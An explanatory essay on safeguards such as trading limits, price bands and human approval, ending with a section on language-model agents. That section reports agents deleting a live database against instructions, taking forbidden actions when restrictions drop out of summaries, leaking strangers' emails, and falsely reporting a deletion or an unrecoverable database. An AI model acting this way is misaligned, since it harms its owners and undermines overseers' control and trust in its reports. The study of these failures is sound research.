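| Rate limit | Actions or money per minute | Slow harm that continues for months |
| Price band | The current price and a recent one | Huge quantities traded at ordinary prices |
| Market-wide halt | An index of the whole market | A collapse in a few securities |
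| Staged release | Results among the first users | Rare harm, delayed harm, and harm that needs everyone at once |
| Human approval | Whatever the reviewer reads | Anything the reviewer isn't shown or has no time to check |

Staged release, which means giving a system to a small group first, can miss rare harms. If a system harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 37% chance of including nobody who is harmed. A trial with a few hundred electric heaters also wouldn't show how a million of them would affect the grid. Even when a trial does reveal a problem, it helps only if someone acts on the results. Australia went ahead with Robodebt although most people in its trial hadn't replied.

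### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order-entry system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion. Two UK regulators later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The table shows how the firm's systems handled the basket, using figures from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

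| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits cancel the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejects orders with missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The rest reach the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Further limits suspend orders during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancels | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

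The hard limits at the order-entry stage cancelled any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. This removed more than half of the basket's value, but the firm had no hard limit on the basket as a whole, so the remaining 291 orders, which averaged about $670 million each, all passed. Boeing similarly limited each push by MCAS but not the combined effect of repeated pushes.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of whole baskets since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket. A limit of 95% of a share's average daily trading volume would also have done so, but the firm applied that limit to orders that bypassed its algorithms and not to orders like these.

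A $4 billion limit would have worked without any information about what the trader meant to do, even though it was 69 times the size of the intended trade. But it would also have let through a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, nearly three times what Citigroup actually sold. A loose cap prevents disasters but leaves the firm exposed to ordinary large mistakes. Citigroup therefore added the $4 billion limit in London and cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

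Without a basket limit, the damage depended on how fast the algorithm sold and how soon it was stopped. It divided each order into small pieces to sell through the day, following the share's past trading pattern. Unlike Waddell & Reed's algorithm, it didn't speed up when its own sales increased trading volume. It sold about $100 million a minute for nearly 14 minutes, in total less than 1% of the amount it had received. Even so, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

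Most of the suspensions seem to have come from a limit on message rate, the number of instructions the system sends in a given time. Another limit, which suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 15% since the order arrived, suspended only eight orders. The firm had raised that limit from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. This was sensible because a tight limit would have interrupted a lot of legitimate trading, but nobody was responsible for lowering it afterwards, and the firm didn't review it again until after the mistake.

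The second regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, found a worse example elsewhere in the firm (*Final Notice*, 2024). Traders changed a limit on order size 985 times in 14 months without the approval that the firm's policy required, and a limit offers little protection if the people it restricts can change it.

### Why human approval failed

The trader had to approve the basket, and did so twice. The first window listed 711 warnings but displayed only 18 at a time. Sixty-five were for hard limits, and the trader could override all the others with one click, without scrolling down. The only warning about the basket's total size, at the bottom of the list, was that the total could not be found because market data was missing.

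The trader had also checked the total in another field, but the figure there was wrong. A price feed had failed, so the software used −1 as the price of an index unit and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

Other fields displayed the correct total, so the error was not simply a case of missing information. After the first window, a second one gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. Unlike better information, a hard limit on the basket would have worked whether or not the trader read what was on the screen.

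The people monitoring the trades did no better. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate them. Its staff were meanwhile phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team, whose software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. The trader had found the mistake alone, when a risk report showed a large and growing bet against European shares.

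Human approval can still help where requests are few and the reviewer can find out something the system can't. The physician using MYCIN could look at the patient. Robodebt's staff, by contrast, had only the software's yearly totals, and Spain's grid operators had too little time. Adding a person to processes like these slows them down without adding much knowledge.

### Price bands in August 2015

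After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced price bands for individual securities. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains how they work. For the most traded securities, the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price of the past five minutes, and it was twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day. If the best offer to buy or sell stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes.

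On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening and triggered 1,278 of these pauses. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them affected just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which own a collection of securities and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings, but to do this safely they need current prices for the ETF and its holdings and must be able to trade both.

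On the morning of August 24, 2015, it was often hard to compare a fund's price with the value of its holdings. Five minutes into trading, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Trading pauses made the comparison harder. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that the exchange used narrow price bands when it reopened funds after a pause, which slowed their recovery and may have caused further delays. Each band was based only on the price of one security, so it could not account for the link between a fund and its holdings.

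The pauses probably didn't start the trouble. Gerig and Murphy found that the funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and that the funds that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest. Heavy selling and missing buyers therefore explain much of the initial fall. One large fund was also extremely volatile even though all the Nasdaq shares it tracked had opened on time. Regulators responded by coordinating reopening better. Under a change the SEC approved in January 2017, a pause lasts until the security's main exchange reopens it (Federal Register, 2017).

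A separate safeguard, which halts the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, didn't trigger. The official index fell only 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. According to a summary of the SEC staff's findings in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on their main exchange. With current prices, its fall would probably have passed 7%. The limit failed because of stale information, but this may have been lucky, since the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40 and a 15-minute halt might have delayed the recovery.

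### Does a nearby halt speed up selling?

The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and several large trading firms, concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. All the shares in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices soon became less erratic.

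The reviewers were judging their own safeguard, and volatile markets often calm down without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison designed to isolate the effect of the halts. It found that prices were more volatile and trading was more expensive immediately after markets reopened, but that people traded more and bought more of the hardest-hit shares. On balance, its findings also support the halts.

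Economists have long worried about a *magnet effect*, in which the prospect of a trading halt could cause the selling that the halt is supposed to stop. Suppose a fund needs to sell shares today. If it waits and the market stays open, it expects a price 1% better. If the market closes for the day first, the delay will cost it 10%. It should sell at once if the chance of a closure is above about 9%. Its sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a closure, which raises the chance of one for the next fund. If the halt lasts only 15 minutes and costs the fund 1%, it should wait unless the chance of a halt is above 50%, so a short halt should have a much weaker magnet effect.

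MIT Sloan describes a model by the finance professor Hui Chen and co-authors that compares a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, the circuit breaker generally lowers prices. The events of October 1997 also fit the theory. Trading stopped for half an hour after prices fell about 4.5%. When it resumed, prices were close to a second trigger that would end trading for the day, and they reached it within 24 minutes. Many people in the industry thought that having the second trigger so close had added to the selling, and the exchanges later moved the triggers further apart.

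The evidence from 2020 for a magnet effect is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices had appeared to fall faster as they neared the trigger. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The MWCB Working Group also rejected a magnet effect, partly because the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to the triggers. This is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how fast people were selling before the halts. On 16 March there was almost no trading before the halt, which came one second after the opening. A strong magnet effect from 15-minute halts looks unlikely, but nobody has tested the 20% trigger that now closes the market for the day, where the theory predicts a stronger effect.

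### When is more knowledge the better repair?

Cutting authority works best when harm builds up quickly, a single number measures it, legitimate work rarely comes near the threshold, and stopping is safe. Knight's and Citigroup's trading met these conditions fairly well.

Social media feeds meet almost none of these conditions. No meter records how much a feed has polarised its readers, and Stray and colleagues needed months to detect even a small change. With a delay that long, r × d is so large that the guarantee is of little use. A platform can cap something countable, such as the number of times people can forward a post, but that cap would restrict flood warnings as much as rumours.

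Harm spread across many people can also stay below every threshold. A false Robodebt bill of $3,250 could fall under a cap on individual debts, even if the department sent hundreds of thousands of them. A monthly cap on the number of bills would have reduced the damage, but it would have blocked correct bills along with false ones. Requiring evidence of fortnightly earnings would have been better, because it limits the software's authority only where the software lacks the data to calculate a debt correctly.

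Giving a system more knowledge works better than limiting its authority when the right action varies from case to case. An allergy record lets the hospital pump protect one patient without denying the others pain relief, which a cap on everyone's dose can't do. More knowledge is also better when stopping does damage, as it did when Spanish solar plants disconnected. But the system has to get the missing fact before it acts, and its objective has to give that fact some weight.

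Owners often need both limits and better information. Boeing's redesign of MCAS added a sensor comparison and tighter limits. Owners can usually add limits first, because they can do so before finding out which facts the system is missing. Citigroup lowered its limit on single orders three days after its trading mistake and had a limit on whole baskets within two weeks. In 2024 it was still fixing other weaknesses that its own auditors and risk staff had identified, and expected to finish by the end of 2025.

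## Do language-model agents avoid these failures?

Limits on authority work badly where the right action varies from case to case, so an owner might hope to replace a narrow program with a language model. A model trained on a vast amount of text can recognise that "Keep Calm and Hit Her" is threatening, or that a picture of a breast in a cancer campaign has a medical purpose, which the programs that handled the T-shirts and the campaign picture could not do.

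Recognising such things takes general knowledge, which the model gets in training. Training can't supply most situational knowledge, the facts of the case at hand, because those facts are private or arose after training ended. Someone has to give the model these facts, or the model has to look them up, and they must stay available until it acts.

### Reading posts

Language models help most clearly when the text contains the facts needed to make a decision. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find hostile political posts on X and change their position in people's feeds. They used a browser extension, so they didn't need the company's cooperation.

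The extension intercepted each feed and sent it to a server, where software picked out the posts about politics and social issues. A language model checked each one for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. It labelled posts with at least four of these features as hostile. In an earlier test, the model had agreed with trained annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

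The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American users completed it. For the first three days, everyone saw their normal feed. After that, some participants' feeds had hostile posts moved far down, while others had extra hostile posts added from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed the same. The table shows the differences from the control groups, with feelings measured on scales from 0 to 100.

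| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.11-point gain in warmth to reversing about three years of growing partisan hostility in the United States. But the true gain could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so it may be very small. The changes in anger and sadness no longer showed up in the survey after the experiment.

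The same model, with equally good information, judged which posts were hostile for both groups' feeds. People became warmer towards their opponents under one rule and colder under the other. This is strong evidence that a ranker needs a suitable objective as well as the ability to understand posts.

The researchers found no significant effect on how much people used or reacted to X, and they think a platform could adopt the method with little effect on its business. That may be optimistic, because people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but a company would want a larger trial before assuming so.

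The result also comes from American users who identified with one of the two main parties, so it doesn't show how often the model would misjudge posts in Burmese or in a minority group's slang. A platform would have to measure errors separately for each language and group.

### X's new ranker

X has rebuilt its ranker since that experiment and published the new code in January 2026. Elon Musk said that AI alone had run the feed since November 2025, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes the company as saying it removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the facts about users and posts that programmers had selected for the old ranker. The new model instead learns from users' activity on the platform. Social Media Today reports that it bases its predictions about each user on the last 128 posts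 they engaged with.

X says it took the transformer, a type of neural network, from the published code of its language model Grok-1 and adapted it for recommendations. Reusing a network's design does not transfer what the original network learned, and a transformer trained on likes and replies learns to predict likes and replies. People often describe this ranker as based on Grok, which wrongly suggests that it understands posts the way a chatbot does.

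The new ranker's target is still engagement, so if it does interpret posts better, it could make some feeds worse. The post insulting nurses had a 3% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, and scored 0.165 under the August 2026 weights. Suppose a better model detects that a particular reader is a nurse and correctly doubles her predicted chance of replying to 6%. The score rises to 0.315, and the post moves up in her feed.

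*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led study that found this kind of mistake on X, where the feed's algorithm treats outrage as a sign of interest. Predicting engagement more accurately would not correct that.

In October 2026 Musk announced two more changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. One new model predicts how long someone will view a post, and another looks for posts people will read to the end. This could be an improvement, because people can reply angrily to a post they haven't finished. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that a provocative claim or a heated argument can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can. X has not disclosed how much weight it will give the new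 predictions.

### Missing, lost or unused

A ranker can only rearrange posts, but an agent can send money or delete files, so a gap in the agent's knowledge of the situation can do more damage. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' failures into ten types, including missing essential information, overlooking relevant information from earlier in the task, and departing from instructions. The list suggests a useful way to divide failures, according to what happened to the fact that should have decided the agent's action.

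| What happened to the fact | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody supplied it | A support agent can't reach a customer's order history | Connect the data, or have the agent ask |
| The system lost it | A summary leaves out the need for a manager's approval | Store restrictions separately from the summary |
| The agent had it but didn't use it | An agent describes a setting as insecure, then applies it | Improve the model, or block the action |

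The order-history example comes from Ezell and colleagues, who imagine a support agent that gives generic advice when a request limit prevents it from retrieving the records. The customer can't tell whether the agent lacked the records or had them and didn't use them. The company needs to find out, because connecting more data won't help an agent that doesn't use the data it already has.

### Who may give the orders?

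Agents often lack reliable information about who they are dealing with. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, files and other tools. Four of the agents they describe ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but twenty AI researchers could interact with the agents over two weeks, and many tried to make them fail. The agents had broad authority, including unrestricted use of the command line and permission to rewrite their own instructions.

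One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which he didn't own, to send him a list of 124 emails by saying he was short of time. He then asked for the contents and received nine messages unrelated to him. The agents generally carried out strangers' requests that didn't look harmful.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a *stakeholder model*, a representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. The setup files named an owner, but the agent had no dependable way to check who was writing. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as text, so text in the email can look like an instruction.

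General knowledge helps only partly. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents recognised a common type of scam and refused to cooperate. But they then checked the story by asking the account that had supposedly been taken over, where the impostor would have answered if the story had been true.

In another case, a researcher who didn't own Ash asked it to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she approved a more drastic option, it reset its own email program, which cut off its access to the mailbox, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and had to set up the agent's email again by hand. Resetting the program could not have removed the copy on the provider's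 server, but Ash acted without finding this out. It could have suggested that the researcher change the password instead.

The agent Jarvis refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in an email but forwarded the whole email, number included, when he asked for that instead. The refusal suggests that Jarvis had the information that such numbers are private, but it seems not to have used that information when forwarding the email.

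This study can't show how common these failures are. It was designed to find vulnerabilities, and one example is enough to establish one. The software was also new and often broke down. The agents did resist some requests. One refused several times to forge the sender's address on an email, and another would not edit stored messages directly, although it was technically able to.

### When the restriction disappears

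An agent can also start with the right information and lose it. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the surrounding software replaces older messages with a summary. A summary that lists what the agent has done and what remains can look complete even if it leaves out what the agent must not do.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested five models on ordinary office and technical jobs in a simulated environment. In one job, the agent had to prepare to return a faulty program to an earlier version, then wait for the person in charge of releases to approve the change. The full instructions included the requirement to wait for approval, but the shortened version kept the goal and left that requirement out. The agent could always finish the job, or report that it was blocked, without breaking a rule.

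In the main experiment, the researchers varied whether the restrictions stayed visible and whether the software made a forbidden action available. The table shows how often agents took a forbidden action. Each figure is based on 300 runs.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions visible | 0% | 9.3% |
| Restrictions left out | 0% | 55% |

Telling agents that the job was urgent had a much smaller effect than the missing restrictions did. Where the restrictions were missing and a forbidden action was available, urgency raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%.

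Reducing the agent's authority prevented more violations than adding to its knowledge. Restoring the restrictions cut violations from 55% to 9.3%, and removing the forbidden action cut them to zero. The zero is true by definition, since an agent can't take an action that doesn't exist, so it doesn't depend on which model the owner uses or how well the model follows instructions.

Removing an action isn't always possible, because the agent may need it after someone gives approval. It is then essential to tell the agent the restrictions. In ten further kinds of job, agents broke the rules in 62% of runs when they weren't told the restrictions, and in none of 250 runs when they were. This is cleaner evidence than any of the historical cases that ignorance of context can cause failures by itself, because the goal, tools and pressure stayed the same and only the information changed.

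Agents committed no violations in 100 runs when a summary kept the restrictions, but committed them in 87% of runs when it left the restrictions out, so shortening the text did no harm in itself. The 87% comes from four kinds of job chosen because they had produced many violations, so 62% is a better guide to the effect across different jobs.

Finding no failures in 100 runs also doesn't rule out occasional ones. Even if the runs were independent, the true failure rate could be nearly 4%. They were not fully independent, because each model repeated the same jobs five times.

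Ying and colleagues removed the restrictions on purpose, so their results show what happens after a restriction is lost, but not how often real software loses one. Even a small chance of loss would add up, because if each summary had a 98% chance of keeping a restriction, and the software summarised the work 20 times, the restriction would survive in only about 67% of tasks. The researchers recommend keeping prohibitions and approval requirements in a permanent record, separate from the summary of progress, and this wouldn't require a better model.

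### Information that changes nothing

Language-model agents still make many mistakes even when the fact that should decide their action is on the screen. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. They wrote 90 tasks, each with a good reason to stop, check or ask, and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

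A third of the tasks looked harmless until the agent read the material. For example, one task was to copy a text file into a comment on someone's social media post, but the file contained a death threat. Another third left out something important. In one, the agent had to run a script that organised files, but the folder held two scripts. Agents often guessed which to run from the file names, and the wrong script deleted everything. The remaining tasks were contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them.

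A second language model judged whether each agent set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it succeeded. The researchers checked a sample of 48 runs by hand and agreed with its judgements about 94% of the time.

| Type of task | Set out to do it | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | 87.4% | 28.9% |
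| Average | 80.8% | 41.3% |

These rates would be far too high as estimates for everyday use, because the researchers refined the tasks through trial runs until they reliably produced this behaviour. The completion rate for contradictory tasks is low partly because nearly half of them couldn't be done. Small models completed few harmful actions, mostly because they weren't capable enough. Llama 3.2, for instance, set out to do the wrong thing in 88.8% of tasks and did it in 17.7%.

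The researchers then added a general instruction to consider safety, privacy and feasibility, and in one version to pause and reflect before each step. With the reflective version, GPT-4.1 set out to do the wrong thing in 44.4% of tasks, down from 84.4%, and Claude Opus 4 in 21.1%, down from 63.3%. The instruction contained no facts about the particular task, so much of the original failure can't have been due to missing information.

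The reminder wasn't always enough. One agent wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure, recommended safer ones and then applied the insecure ones. Another noted that a 20,000-gigabyte partition was unrealistic on a 54-gigabyte disk, but went ahead because the user had asked for it. A hard limit that blocked the command would have worked, as would a model that acted on its own reasoning. More facts about file permissions or disks would not have helped, because the agents had already recognized the problems.

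The agents that chose a script by its name didn't know what each script did, but they could have read both files in seconds. They often didn't, even though an agent with good general knowledge should at least be able to recognise which facts it needs to look up before acting.

### A shop and a database

In 2025, Anthropic had an agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose stock, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work.

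According to Anthropic, the agent sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, although it could have looked this up. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. It also didn't change its approach after a customer pointed out that it was charging $3 for a drink that employees could get free from a nearby fridge.

In later trials, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better records of its costs and made it check prices and delivery times before answering customers. The shop's finances improved, although people could still talk the agent into bad deals. Anthropic made these changes together, so the trials don't show how much each contributed.

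In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, though he was able to.

Lemkin had given the agent the restriction, so it either lost the restriction or still had it and didn't apply it. We can't tell which from his account of what the agent did. Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones. This protects against both failures, because an agent that can reach only a test copy can't delete the real data. The separation has to work, however, and in 2026 AI laboratories' own agents reached real organisations during misconfigured tests.

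### Compared with fixed rules

A fixed rule is usually much faster and cheaper than a language model. Piccardi and colleagues' extension added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed. Knight Capital's router made about 4,500 trades every three seconds, so a similar check on every order would be impractical. A model could instead monitor the router from outside. If it had detected the fault and stopped the router in three seconds, Knight would have lost about $500,000 rather than $460 million. But a fixed rule comparing orders received with shares bought would have found the fault sooner and cost almost nothing.

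Speed matters less when the model's judgement can be reused. A social media company could have a model assess each post once, when someone publishes it, and use the result for every reader. Assessing whether a post would upset a particular reader would take far more computation, because the model would have to repeat the work for each one.

Fixed rules are also more predictable than language-model agents. When one researcher asked the agents Mira and Doug to move a file, Mira did it and Doug refused, although both used Claude Opus 4.6. Their separate memories and conversations may explain the difference, but an owner who had tested only Doug would have wrongly expected Mira to refuse. Doug later warned Mira about the request, and Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests from that researcher. The change was sensible, but it meant that an earlier test of Mira no longer showed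 how it would behave.

Robodebt's averaging made the same mistake in thousands of cases, but that consistency let Peter Whiteford identify the problem from outside the department. A language model that assessed each case differently might have produced fewer false debts, but it would have been harder to show what was wrong with the rest.

A learned model is harder to audit than a written rule, even when its code is public, because an auditor can learn little from the code about what the model will favour. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, considers X's newer code less transparent than it first appears. Earlier versions showed special treatment of Musk's posts, while the selection now depends on a trained model. X has continued to publish code, and Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that the August 2026 release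 included the system for filtering problematic content.

An agent leaves a readable record of its steps, which would have been useful to Knight's staff. But the record can be very long, and software is not yet good at finding the mistake in it. Bi and colleagues inserted known errors into successful runs and asked language models to diagnose them. The best model working alone, GPT-5.1, identified the cause only 18.15% of the time. Their own method, which organises the record into a chart of reasoning and actions and then checks it for each type of failure, had an accuracy of about 28% to 54% on these runs.

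Investigators can't rely on an agent's own report of what it did. Ash reported a deletion that hadn't happened, and Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep activity logs and records of how they built the system and what tools it used. An investigator could then check whether a restriction was still in the agent's input when it acted, and so tell whether the system had lost the restriction or the agent had failed to use it.

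### Old failures and new ones

Language-model agents should be less likely to fail by misreading the material in front of them. A language model could have connected the Portuguese words for breast cancer with the pictures on Instagram, and it could have checked each of the 11,200 T-shirt slogans. It might also have used the titles and descriptions of the Syrian videos to recognise more of them as evidence.

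Broader knowledge would not have helped much where the deciding fact was missing from the system's data. Google's software could not have determined from the father's photographs that a nurse had requested them, however much medical knowledge it had. A model given Robodebt's yearly totals would have had no record of anyone's fortnightly pay. It might have warned that averaging was unreliable, but officials had continued despite the same warning from people.

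Language-model agents have repeated some of these failures in a new form. Shapira and colleagues report that agents turned brief requests into background programs with no stopping condition. Knight's router also kept running because it had no working record of when its job was finished. The agents had far more general knowledge than the router, but they still did not always set a stopping point.

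Other failures are largely new. An order router can't invent a bank account, give a discount because someone pleads for it, falsely report that it has deleted a file, or lose a restriction because a summary left it out. Language models can fail in these ways because of the same flexibility that makes them useful, which lets them act on any sentence, including a misleading or incomplete one.

Newer models may do better, but these studies can't show by how much. Shayegani and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Ying and colleagues tested more recent models, but two of the five were "flash" versions, a name companies usually give to smaller, faster models. Progress between generations also wasn't always large. GPT-5 set out to do the wrong thing in 85.5% of tasks, compared with 84.4% for GPT-4.1, although it completed the harmful action less often (45.5%,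 compared with 54.1%).

A better model should help most when an agent has the deciding fact but doesn't use it. It can't recover a restriction that is missing from its input, but it may make the agent more likely to ask before doing something serious. When Ying and colleagues tested five models with the restrictions missing, one broke the rules in 30% of runs and another in 92%, so the choice of model can matter even when they all lack the information they need.
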